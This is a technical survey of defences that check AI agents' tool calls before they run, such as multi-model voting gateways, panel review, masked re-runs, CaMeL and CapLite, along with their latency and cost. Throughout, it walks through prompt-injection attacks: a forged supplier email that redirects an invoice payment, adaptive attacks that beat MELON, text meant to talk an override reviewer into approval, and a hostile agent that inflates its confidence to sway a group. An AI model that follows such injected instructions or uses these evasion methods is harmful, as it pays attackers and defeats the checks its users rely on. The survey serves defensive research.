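| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel's 0.3% rate is about two approvals in 600 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.8%. The panel also rejected fewer safe changes than the self-checking model did, so it was not simply more cautious. Its median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level.

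The fixed rules did badly because they checked only the request itself, such as whether it opened an administrative port to the public internet. Whether a deletion is safe may depend on what other backups exist, which the rules could not check.

#### Diversity or better models?

The two panels differed in the quality of their members as well as in their mix of base models, so the comparison is weaker evidence for mixing base models than it appears. The mixed panel used two leading general-purpose models from different providers, a compact model designed for speed and a locally hosted model specialised in code. The single-family panel consisted only of copies of the compact model. A fair test of diversity would include a panel of copies of one of the leading models, which He and Yu did not run. They also did not test a single leading model as a separate reviewer, which would be the cheapest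 alternative to a panel.

Their stress test gives some idea of how much the difference in quality matters. They resampled the recorded votes to set the correlation between the reviewers' mistakes, from 0 (no tendency to fail together) to 1.

| Correlation between reviewers' mistakes | Unsafe changes approved by the mixed panel | Unsafe changes approved by the single-family panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
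| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

In the main results, the mixed panel approved 20.7 percentage points fewer unsafe changes than the single-family panel. The gap was still 12.6 points at a correlation of 1, where a panel gains nothing from its members having different blind spots. More than half of the mixed panel's advantage would therefore remain without any independence between its members. This is most likely because its models were better, though the vetoes may also have helped.

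The single-family panel's main result was 21.0%, the same as its result under full correlation, where all members make the same mistakes. This supports the rule that products built on one base model should count as one voter.

The mixed panel's 0.3%, however, lies between the stress test's results for correlations of 0 and 0.25, so its members' mistakes on these scenarios seem to have been only weakly related. An attacker may be able to cause mistakes that are much more strongly correlated. In the TRAP tests of web agents, the correlation between GPT-5's failures and Claude Sonnet 3.7's works out at about 0.66. The stress test's percentages can't be carried over to such attacks, because they also depend on how often each reviewer fails alone. But they rise steeply over the upper half of the correlation range, which includes the TRAP figure.

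#### What each part contributed

He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the vetoes, the panel approved 3.7% of unsafe changes, and with all votes treated as equally reliable it approved 2.1%. Replacing the specialist roles with generic ones had a much larger effect. The panel then approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones.

A mixture of models was not enough to produce the 0.3% result. The reviewers also needed instructions about what to look for, and these suited the test well. The scenarios included deleting old backups and editing access policies, and the panel had one role for backups and another for access policy. The researchers generated all the scenarios from templates, so the 400 test cases probably resemble the 100 used to set the weights. An operator whose agents make other kinds of mistakes should expect a weaker result.

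One ablation is hard to interpret. A configuration labelled "no diversity" approved 6.9% of unsafe changes, compared with 21.0% for a single model family and 14.8% for generic roles. If it had removed both model and role diversity, it should have done worse than either. He and Yu don't define the configuration. It may only have turned off the rule that enforces a mixture, which would leave many panels mixed by chance. For at least three of the configurations, the combined accuracy score also doesn't follow from the error rates printed beside it and the stated number of trials. He and Yu call the ablations preliminary, and the exact figures are best treated that way.

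Outsiders cannot easily check these results. The paper does not name the models, on the grounds that providers change them over time, and says that the scenarios and exact model identifiers will be released later.

#### No injection in the test

The 0.3% is not an attack success rate, because none of the scenario types He and Yu list contains injected text, although their threat model includes prompt injection. The unsafe proposals are mistakes of judgement, such as removing the last working backup, and nobody was trying to persuade the reviewers to approve them.

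Any reviewer that reads text an attacker can influence can itself fall for an injection. To reduce this risk, the system passes data to reviewers in fixed fields, marks it as separate from their instructions and uses different models. He and Yu expect an injection written for one model to be less likely to work on the others. They did not measure this, and the competition attacks that transferred from Claude Opus 4.5 to other models give reason to doubt it. They acknowledge that injection remains a risk and that their correlation estimates, which compare reviewers in pairs, may miss failures shared by three or more reviewers.

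The experiment suggests that a panel of capable models with specialised roles can catch dangerous changes that an agent makes by mistake and misses when it checks its own work. It is not known how well the same panel would work against an attacker.

### LogAct

Balakrishnan and colleagues, a team at Meta, tested voters against prompt injection. In their system, several separate programs write to a shared log. A program called the driver requests the model's next action and writes it to the log. One or more voters read the action and write their votes. A decider reads the votes and writes either "commit" or "abort", and an executor runs the action only after a commit.

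Each program may write only certain kinds of entry to the log. The executor, which runs code that a model has written, can't add a vote. Depending on its policy, the decider lets every action through, follows the first vote, requires approval from two kinds of voter, or accepts approval from either kind.

The team ran the system on AgentDojo with an unnamed model from 2024. The first voter was an ordinary program with a large set of rules. The second was a language model that could override the rules when they blocked something legitimate. The team also ran a newer model with no defence.

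| Setup | Attack success rate | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no defence | 48.2% | 81.4% |
| Older model with rules | 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Older model with rules and a model override | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Newer model, no defence | 0% | 91.8% |

The rules stopped every attack that needed an action. The remaining 1.4% of attacks succeeded through the agent's answer to the user, so the voters had no action to block. But the rules also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only about half of its tasks. The override recovered most of this loss without letting more attacks through. With the override, utility was 3 percentage points lower than for the undefended agent, and tasks took 12.2 seconds on average instead of 6.7.

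These are good numbers, but the rules were fitted to the attacks they later blocked, because the team created them by having a language model study the older model's own runs on the benchmark. Balakrishnan and colleagues say the low attack success rate is unsurprising for that reason. Rules written before anyone had seen the attacks would probably block fewer of them.

#### Why this is not a vote of independent models

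The test used only one language model, as both the agent and the override voter, so it provides no evidence on whether different base models resist the same injection.

The decider committed an action if either of the two voters approved it, which is a quorum of 1 of 2. A second voter can make such a system more useful but not safer than the rules alone, because it can only allow actions that the rules have rejected. With a quorum of 2 of 2, the override could not have restored any of the lost tasks.

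The votes were not independent either. The system called the override model only after the rules had rejected an action, and prompted it to consider that rejection along with the user's request and the results of earlier actions.

Still, although the older model carried out the attacker's goal in almost half of the cases as an agent, it apparently approved none of the attacks that the rules had blocked when it served as the override's reviewer and read much of the same untrusted text. This is relevant to panel review because a model may be better at detecting that a payment doesn't match the user's request when checking the payment is its only job.

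However, AgentDojo's standard injections address only the agent doing the task, not a reviewer. An attacker who knew about the override could add a sentence arguing that the rules were mistaken in this case. If it persuaded the reviewer, that one model's approval would be enough to run the action. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

Without any voters, the newer model did better than the defended older one on both measures. The team notes that the newer model came out after AgentDojo and may have been exposed to the benchmark, so its 0% may not hold for unfamiliar attacks. Even so, a voting panel needs to improve on the best single model its owner could use, not just on an older one.

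The team considered running several copies of the whole agent, as Byzantine systems do, but rejected the idea. They saw no reasonable basis for assuming a limit on how many copies would misbehave, and they thought the 3f + 1 copies required would cost too much. A gateway needs only 2f + 1 models, so the objection about cost is weaker there, but the objection about assuming a limit applies in full.

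### Should the models talk before they vote?

The reviewers in He and Yu's system vote separately. In many other systems, language models exchange answers and reasons first, and two studies appear to disagree about how safe this is. One found that a single hostile participant was enough to ruin an agreement, and the other reported that groups of seven could tolerate six hostile members.

#### A number that everyone must share

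In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, copies of the open model Qwen3 each start with a random number from 0 to 50 and have to settle on one number. In every round, each copy sends all the others a number and a short justification, and then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds only if all the honest copies hold the same number and one of them started with it.

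Even with no hostile members, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. Groups using the larger version of the model succeeded 67.4% of the time, and those using the smaller one 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Telling the larger model that hostile participants might exist, when there were none, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

With one to four hostile copies among eight honest ones, nearly all failures were games that ran out of time, and the honest copies rarely settled on an invalid number.

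Anand and Pappas obtained similar results in their version of the game and tested whether more rounds would help. They used six hostile copies and 15 honest ones, a mixture for which agreement is possible under the Byzantine theorem. The honest copies did not agree in any of the 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

#### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, had groups of seven models answer questions together. In the first experiment, one member was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older, weaker model that is counted as malicious in the paper. When all members could read each other's answers, the group was right on nine of ten maths problems and eight of ten questions testing safety judgement.

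The six weaker models were malicious only in that they were more likely to be wrong. Their prompts contained no harmful instructions and told them to be helpful assistants and solve the problem. The team picked the ten questions in each set because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong.

Even so, the weaker models did quite well at maths. Before the seven members exchanged answers, 62.9% of their individual answers were right, an average of 4.4 correct members per question. If GPT-4o-mini was right every time, the six "malicious" members must have been right about 57% of the time. On many questions a simple majority would already have had the correct answer, so the group did not have to overcome six opponents.

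Zheng and colleagues then added a rule based on confidence. Each member adopts the answer of any member more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only for breaking ties. The team measured confidence in two ways:

- They asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. When all the members could communicate directly, the group was right on nine of ten maths problems but only three of ten safety questions.
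- They trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. Here they used two versions of Llama, an open model. Only one answer in seven was right at the start, yet the group ended up right on all ten questions in both sets.

The claim about six malicious agents in seven comes from the second result. It holds only if a classifier correctly identifies the one good answer and the six malicious agents cannot tamper with the classifier's score. A gateway that uses closed commercial models could not run such a classifier.

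#### One agent that lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) retested the stated-confidence version against a real adversary. Four copies of GPT-5, two of GPT-4o and one hostile agent answered 30 common-sense questions. The hostile agent gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.

The average accuracy of the seven members fell from 69.0% to 14.3% after they exchanged answers. The GPT-5 copies fell from 85% to 17%. Counting the first answers would probably have given the right result on most questions, since the hostile agent had only one vote out of seven. The confidence rule removed that protection, because six members who agree on an answer with a confidence of 0.95 lose to a single member who claims 1.

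The fall was smaller, from 52.7% to 42.3%, on 100 harder maths problems with weaker models in the group, so its size varies with the task and the models.

Lee and colleagues propose that each member should score the others' answers and ignore the reliability they report for themselves. Each member then discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and reconsiders its answer using the rest. Average accuracy on the common-sense questions was 69.5% both before and after the exchange, and on the maths problems it rose from 53.7% to 54.1%. The members avoided being misled but gained almost nothing from the exchange, so a designer would have to ask whether the extra model calls were worthwhile.

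#### Why the tasks give different answers

A model can check the answer to a maths problem by working through the steps. If one member gives a sound argument, the others can verify it and switch to its answer, even if they began in the majority. In the number game, no number is better than any other, so no argument can favour one. The members can only try to predict which number the group will settle on, and a hostile participant can keep changing which number seems likely.

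The studies also use different standards for success. The number game requires every honest member to hold the same value, whereas Zheng and colleagues count a success when the group chooses the right answer. The weaker models in the first maths experiment also cooperated with the group, unlike the hostile members in the number game, which acted to disrupt it.

The invoice has a correct account number, just as the maths problems have correct answers, but a model can't work out the number by reasoning. If model A produces an argument for account 9999, models B and C can't disprove it with a calculation.

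The hostile agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* also differ from the attacker behind the email about account 9999, because they tried to prevent any agreement rather than steer the group towards a chosen number. The finding that groups rarely settled on an invalid number is therefore weak reassurance against an attacker who wants a particular payment.

Discussion is more promising when the models can check a claim themselves. If one model notices that the lines of an invoice do not add up to $480, the others can repeat the sum. A designer could also decide the result by counting the models' private votes before any discussion. The models could then discuss the case to help write an explanation for the person who has to resolve a disagreement.

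The experiment with the lying agent is also relevant to weighted votes. He and Yu avoid the worst of the problem because their software calculates each reviewer's confidence from its record. But a model that has judged a thousand ordinary contracts correctly keeps its high weight even when an injection fools it. Equal votes and a fixed quorum are easier to reason about as protection against injection, since the designer knows how many models an attacker has to fool.

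### Combining models one token at a time

A program can also combine several models while they are generating text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the simplest form of token-level collaboration, the program averages the models' probabilities, picks a token and adds it to a single text that all the models continue.

The models write one call together, so there are no separate versions of an email to match, and differences in wording can't prevent a result. This is an advantage over majority voting when calls contain free text.

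Averaging the models' probabilities does not give the same protection as counting their votes. Suppose three models have written a payment call as far as the account number, and the attacker's account is 9999. The injection has worked on model A, which gives 9999 a probability of 0.99. Models B and C give 1111 the higher probability, but each still gives 9999 a probability of 0.3. The average for 9999 is 0.53, so the program picks the attacker's account. If each model had instead voted for its most probable account, 1111 would have won by two votes to one.

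Averaging can also give the better result. If A and B each give 9999, the attacker's account, a probability of 0.6 and C gives it 0.1, the average is 0.43 and the program picks 1111. A majority vote would pick 9999. Which method is safer depends on whether fooled models tend to be more confident than the others, and attackers have an incentive to write emails that make them so.

The program could instead require q models to prefer the same token at each step. That restores the counting rule for each token, but not for the whole call. Once a token is chosen, every model must continue from it, even those that voted against it. If the text already says that the supplier's bank details have changed, a model that the injection did not fool may still add the new account number because it naturally comes next. In replicated proposing, each model finishes its own call before another model's output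 can influence it.

Token-level collaboration also faces practical obstacles. Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, so one model's next token may be only part of another's. Commercial services often return probabilities for just a few tokens, or for none. The models must also exchange data at every token to stay synchronised. The method is therefore easiest with open models on the operator's own machines, but a panel limited to those would exclude the closed models that have resisted injection best.

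## Other ways to check a tool call, compared with a vote

A voting gateway gives the same text to different models. Other defences need only one model. Some run that model again on altered text and check whether it still proposes the same call, and others use ordinary code to limit how an email's contents can affect the agent's actions. The extra models in a vote are justified only if voting adds something to these defences.

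### Running the same model on altered text

*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request. The reasoning in *MELON* is that a hijacked agent's next call depends less on the user's task and more on the attacker's. In the invoice case, it works like this:

1. The normal run reads the emails and proposes `send_payment(account="9999", amount=480)`.
2. A masked run receives the same emails in one block, but with a neutral task that normally needs no tools in place of the user's request.
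3. The defence stores every call that the masked run proposes.
4. If the payment closely resembles a stored call, the defence flags an attack.

The attacker's email contains a command to pay account 9999, so the masked run may propose that payment even without the user's request. A payment to account 1111 should appear only in the normal run. A false notice that the supplier has changed banks is harder to catch because it contains no command. Nothing in it prompts a payment in the masked run, so the normal run's payment to 9999 has no match and isn't flagged. A genuine invoice that says "please pay by Friday" could cause a false alarm, because the masked run may propose the same legitimate payment as the normal run.

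He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request and alter the emails instead:

1. The agent reads the original emails and proposes a payment.
2. A helper model rewrites the emails. It turns structured data into sentences and commands into reports, so "Pay account 9999" becomes something like "The text states that account 9999 should receive the payment".
3. The agent chooses its next call again, using the rewritten emails and an unchanged record of its earlier calls.
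4. Code compares the results. If the second run proposes an identical call, the original call runs. If it doesn't use the same tool at all, the defence blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning, and carries on.

The judge is given only the user's request and the competing calls, so it has little basis for choosing between 1111 and 9999, just like a panel reviewer that has not read the emails. He et al. also exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine the argument that the attacker wants to change. The invoice example is close to such a case, since the user left the account number to the emails but presumably meant the printing firm's own.

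He and colleagues tested both defences, and the CaMeL system described below, on AgentDojo with four kinds of fixed attack. The table gives their averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured time per task under one of the attacks.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini | Attack success, Llama | Tasks completed without an attack, Gemini | Tasks completed without an attack, Llama | Seconds per task, Gemini | Seconds per task, Llama |
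|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 15.5% | 57.6% | 59.8% | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| MELON | 0.3% | 10.5% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 16.6 | 29.5 |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 0% | 67.4% | 54.3% | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 165.5 | 105.4 |

MELON adds roughly one model call per step, about the same as adding one voter. AttriGuard adds a second run of the agent, rewrites each new tool result and sometimes calls the judge.

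He and colleagues then took 61 cases and gave an attacking program a description of each defence and 200 attempts per case. On Gemini, the program beat MELON in 82.0% of cases and AttriGuard in 6.6% (four cases). On Llama, it beat AttriGuard in 9.8%. They ran AttriGuard at a stricter setting for this test and did not include CaMeL. An attacker could beat MELON with an instruction that applies only if the user has asked for a payment, because the masked run would ignore it.

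Altering the text could stop an injection that works on every model in a panel, which a vote can't do. This matters because attacks that work on strong models often transfer to others. But both runs use the same base model, so if a false bank notice works on that model in either wording, the payment goes through. A different model might reject the notice. A gateway could combine the two methods by sending rewritten emails to one of its replicas, but none of these studies tried this.

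In AttriGuard's test with GPT-4.1-mini, replacing the judge with exact matching lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 67.0% to 63.0%. Both runs used the same model, so the drop would probably be larger for a gateway that compares different models. He and colleagues also tell the agent to propose all independent calls in the same step, which would reduce the ordering problem in a vote.

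### Limiting what an email can decide

CaMeL builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which keeps the model that plans away from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it also tracks where each piece of data came from. For the invoice:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the emails. It writes a short Python program that reads the inbox, finds the account and amount on the printing firm's invoice, and makes the payment.
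2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the payment, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The attacker's email can't add a second payment, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the email. But it can still make the quarantined model return 9999. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an agent takes a recipient's address from an email. An injection can't change the message's subject or body, but the address keeps its untrusted tag.

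If the policy forbids paying any account number found in an email, it blocks payments to both 9999 and 1111. If it allows such payments, the attacker may get the money.

CaMeL resists attacks very well, but agents complete far fewer tasks with it. Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks against it on five models, and the attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any model and never in the Banking suite. When there was no attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites a much smaller drop, from 84% to 77%, reported in CaMeL's own paper.

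*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, but the reduction can still be large for a capable agent. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of tasks undefended and only 38.6% with CaMeL. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the long programs its planner has to write.

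Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, designed a simpler system for small models, in which no model writes a program or a policy:

1. Fixed rules read the tool definitions. They classify `send_payment` as a tool that changes something, and its account and amount as "authority" arguments, which decide whom or what the call affects.
2. A planner that sees only the user's request commits to one payment, with blanks for the account and amount.
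3. A reader searches the inbox with read-only tools.
4. Code collects possible values from the emails. For authority arguments, it discards any value that the user's request does not state. A model can only choose from what remains.
5. Nothing remains for the invoice, because the user gave neither an account nor an amount. CapLite asks the user to confirm.

If the user had asked the assistant to pay $480 to account 1111, the payment could have gone through, and no email could have redirected it. Injected text can't add a call that changes something, or send money to an account that the user didn't state or confirm. It can still influence dates and the wording of messages. A careless user might also confirm account 9999.

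Xu and colleagues tested 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer:

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite's zero follows from its design, so the tests mainly show that the code works as intended. The low completion rate is more informative. In about 43% of the failures on clean tasks, the planner had committed to the wrong calls or left out one that the task needed. Requests for confirmation accounted for only 8% to 12% of failures. Nobody answered those requests in the test, so a real user who did would complete somewhat more tasks.

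CapLite needs both of its restrictions. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when Xu and colleagues let values from the emails fill authority arguments, and 53 succeeded when they let the planner add calls after reading.

#### Figures that cannot go in one ranking

With no attack present, CaMeL completes between 24.9% and 77% of tasks across these sources, depending largely on the models. The sources also use different test cases. He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attack cases as outside the scope of their defence, and Ma and colleagues left out the whole Workspace suite.

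Studies also use "adaptive" to describe very different attackers. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 4.6% of the time in Ma and colleagues' tests and 52.5% of the time in He and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues' attacker saw only how often an injection worked and had six rounds to improve it, while He and colleagues' attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 attempts per case. None of these results is comparable with the estimates derived from TRAP for a three-model vote, because TRAP used other models, tasks and attacks.

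### Agreement is not authorisation

The main objection to voting is that models can agree on a call the user never authorised. Suppose the user says "do what the printing firm's email asks", and an attacker has sent an email in the firm's name with instructions to pay account 9999. A model that proposes this payment is following the user's request, given the information it has. The other models have no more information about whether the email is genuine, so they could all vote for the payment without any of them malfunctioning.

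Ma and colleagues found an attack of this kind. The user asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a text file. Their attacking program wrote text that looked like the rest of the bill, named the attacker's account as the payee and stated that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard, which looks for instructions, let it through, and an agent running GPT-4o-mini paid the attacker.

Their results for the three kinds of request show how much the risk depends on what the user leaves unspecified. The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks with no defence.

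| Model | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 36.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 11.0% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

The last column comes from only 24 attack cases built on four user tasks, so one case changes a figure by about four percentage points. On AgentDyn, which has 114 such cases, Gemini was more vulnerable when the request left details open (65.5%) than when it left the action open (52.6%). It was much less vulnerable when the request was fully specified (23.6%).

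Ma and colleagues tested one model at a time, so these figures do not show how often several models would agree on the attacker's call. But the fixed attack, which gave every model the same wording, produced the same order on four of the five models. Models from different developers therefore tend to fail on the same kinds of request, which makes a vote less effective.

Rules about where a value came from address the objection more directly. One defence in the same tests, ROPE, blocks a sensitive argument unless its value traces back to the user. Attacks against it succeeded at most 8.3% of the time across all three groups and all models. When there was no attack, ROPE lowered the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 59.6%.

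### What a vote adds

One argument for voting is that it needs no hand-written policy. CaMeL needs policies for each set of tools, so Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn. They note that in an earlier test on AgentDyn, CaMeL let no attacks succeed but also completed no tasks. Having the agent's own model write the policy is risky. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that does this, and attacks succeeded on 14 of their 15 models.

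This advantage is smaller than it first appears. CapLite derives its policy from the tool definitions, and when it classified 74 tools by whether they only read or also change something, every result matched independent labels. A voting gateway also needs some policy, because a developer has to mark which arguments must match.

The stronger reply is that a vote can catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to refund Alice $20 and Bob $200, and the model swaps the amounts. CapLite's check would pass both payments, because the request contains every name and amount. Other models would probably propose the right payments and outvote the model that swapped them. Similarly, a rule about sources can't detect that a folder the user named holds the only working backup. With no attacker present, the mixed panel in He and Yu's experiment caught nearly all mistakes of that sort.

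### Combining rules with a vote

The natural division is to let rules decide whether the user has authorised a call and to let the models judge whether it is sensible. For the household assistant, that might look like this:

| Proposed call | Rules | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Allow it | Not needed |
| Pay an account that the user typed or has paid before | Check the account and a spending limit | Check that the bill and amount are right |
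| Pay an account found only in an email | Stop and ask the user | Can't authorise the payment |
| Send an email to someone the user named | Check the recipient and attachments | Review the exact draft |
| Do whatever an email asks | Allow only tools that the user has approved for this | Check that the action makes sense |

If the user has paid the printing firm before, a payment to 1111 passes the rule and goes to the vote. The rule blocks a payment to 9999 even if all the models support it.

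The vote must not be able to overturn a refusal by the rules, as the override model in *LogAct* could. If a call has to pass both checks, an attacker has to beat both, but either check can also block a legitimate call.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested a rule-based monitor rather than a vote. The monitor tied each permitted call to the user's task. The two small Qwen models behind it proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let the attack succeed in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The details of the rules mattered a great deal. Of 33 attack variants, a monitor with simple argument checks would have let through 18, and the task-bound one only 1.

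Attacks that get past good rules mostly place misleading content inside a permitted call, such as a phishing link in an email to the right person. A panel could review that content. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding a model-based detector and marking untrusted text cut the success rate of single attacks on the task-bound monitor from about 4% to 0.3%. These measures made no difference when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent's model. A vote might help in the same limited way, but the simulation relied on assumptions about how models behave.

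A vote may be most useful before the agent reads any email. CaMeL and CapLite both plan from the user's request alone, so several models could vote on the plan without seeing anything the attacker wrote. The models could still make the same mistakes, but an attacker couldn't choose the input to cause them. Planning errors were CapLite's largest source of failure, and its plans are short lists of calls, which are easier to compare than CaMeL's programs.

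## Delay, compute and wrongly blocked actions

Several models can vote on a plan once per task. If a gateway instead puts every tool call to a vote, each step requires running the extra models and waiting for their votes, and honest models may fail to agree at any step.

### Waiting for the q-th reply

In replicated proposing, the models work at the same time. If they all propose the same call, the gateway can run it as soon as the q-th reply arrives.

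Suppose each reply takes 1 second on average and the delays are independent and exponentially distributed. Under that distribution, a reply that hasn't arrived is no closer to arriving because the gateway has already waited a while. With three replies outstanding, the first arrives after a third of a second on average. The second takes another half second, and the third takes a full second more. In general, the q-th of n replies takes an average of

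1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − q + 1) seconds.

| Rule | Average delay |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 s |
| 2 of 3 | 0.83 s |
| 3 of 3 | 1.83 s |
| 3 of 5 | 0.78 s |
| 5 of 5 | 2.28 s |

A 2 of 3 vote is slightly faster than one model here, but only if the first two replies match, because then the gateway doesn't have to wait for the slowest one. When the attacker's email has fooled model A, the gateway must wait for both B and C to approve the payment to the printing firm, which takes 1.5 seconds on average.

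Real delays don't follow this distribution. Every reply takes some minimum time, because the model has to process the history and write the call. If the average reply takes 1 second, of which 0.8 seconds is fixed and only the rest varies, a 2 of 3 vote takes 0.97 seconds and a 3 of 3 vote takes 1.17. Models also differ in speed. With models that usually take 1, 2 and 6 seconds, a 2 of 3 vote takes about 2 seconds, twice as long as the fastest model alone. The delays also aren't independent, since a long history slows every model.

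Patel and colleagues report that waiting for all five parallel samples took about 47% longer than waiting for one. If the delays had been exponentially distributed, it would have taken 128% longer, so their models' delays apparently varied much less than an exponential distribution would predict.

An operator can pay for faster replies. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at double the price. SpaceXSI, which sells the Grok models, also charges double for priority processing, according to its *Pricing*. Faster replies are worth buying only for a model that the gateway often has to wait for.

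### Waiting for reviewers

Panel review adds to the proposer's delay because the reviewers can't start until there is a call to review. With the same 1-second exponential reply times, a proposer and two reviewers take 1.5 seconds on average if one approval is enough and 2.5 seconds if both must approve. Each is two thirds of a second longer than replicated proposing with three models when the same number of models must agree. The gap may be smaller if reviewers write less than the proposer.

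Replicated proposing loses its speed advantage when one model works alone until it proposes a consequential call. The gateway polls the other models only then, so their delay is added to the first model's.

He and Yu measured the time from the submission of a proposal to a completed vote in Semantic Quorum Assurance, their panel-review system:

| Risk of the change | Reviewers | Median delay | Tokens per vote |
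|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1.45 s | 8,100 |
| Medium | 4 | 2.36 s | 32,400 |
| High | 7 | 4.12 s | 82,700 |

The conditions were favourable, since the reviewers ran in parallel in containers that the system had already started. Even so, 1% of the low-risk votes took more than 2.64 seconds. Each model call could run for up to 20 seconds, and the system could retry a malformed answer twice, so a single reviewer could in principle take a minute.

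Seven reviewers used ten times as many tokens as two, so each one processed almost three times as much text, presumably because riskier changes come with more evidence to read. An operator who estimates token use only from the number of reviewers would therefore underestimate it for the most important votes.

A slow vote may also expire, since an approval lapses when the system's state changes. If two changes are under review and one goes through, the other needs a new review. He and Yu reduce this problem by tracking the state of each part of the infrastructure separately, so that a change to one database doesn't invalidate a vote about another.

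They consider the delays acceptable for configuration changes and database migrations, but far too long for decisions that a network makes on every request. A four-second delay would also hardly matter when paying an invoice, but it would be more noticeable in an agent that clicks through dozens of web pages while its user watches.

### The price of one round

Suppose the history and tool list total 20,000 tokens and each model replies with 500 tokens. The table uses autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Mistral's *Pricing*.

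| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.090 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $0.043 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.034 |
| All three | | | $0.167 |

The three-model round costs 85% more than Opus alone rather than three times as much, because the two added models are cheaper. Saving money this way may make the agent less safe if the cheaper models are easier to fool.

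Input makes up 90% of the total cost, so most of the money is spent sending the same history to three companies. Input's share falls if the models reason at length before they answer. SpaceXSI bills for reasoning tokens as well as the final reply. If each model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning at its output price, the round would cost $0.334, twice as much as without that reasoning.

List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a task will cost. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cost $2.01, although they scored 46 and 45 respectively. Mistral Large 4, launched in October 2026, cost $1.13 at list price and half that with its launch discount. An operator comparing panels should run each one on a sample of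 real tasks and measure the cost.

Long histories can also raise the price per token. Grok 4.7's prices double for the whole request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, while Opus 5.5 charges the same rate up to its limit of a million tokens.

He and Yu report much lower dollar figures, at $0.0048 for an average low-risk vote and $0.080 for a high-risk one. The high-risk figure works out at about $0.97 per million tokens. At Opus 5.5's input price, the same 82,700 tokens would cost $0.33 even if none were output. He and Yu used a fixed price list and a mixture of models that included a compact one, and they warn against treating the dollar values as stable, so their token counts are more useful for planning.

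### Caching and fewer votes

Most of the history stays the same from one step to the next, and with prompt caching, providers charge less for input they have recently processed. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a twentieth of the input price each time a request reuses it. Grok 4.7's cached input costs a quarter of the normal price. Mistral advertises savings of up to 90% on repeated input.

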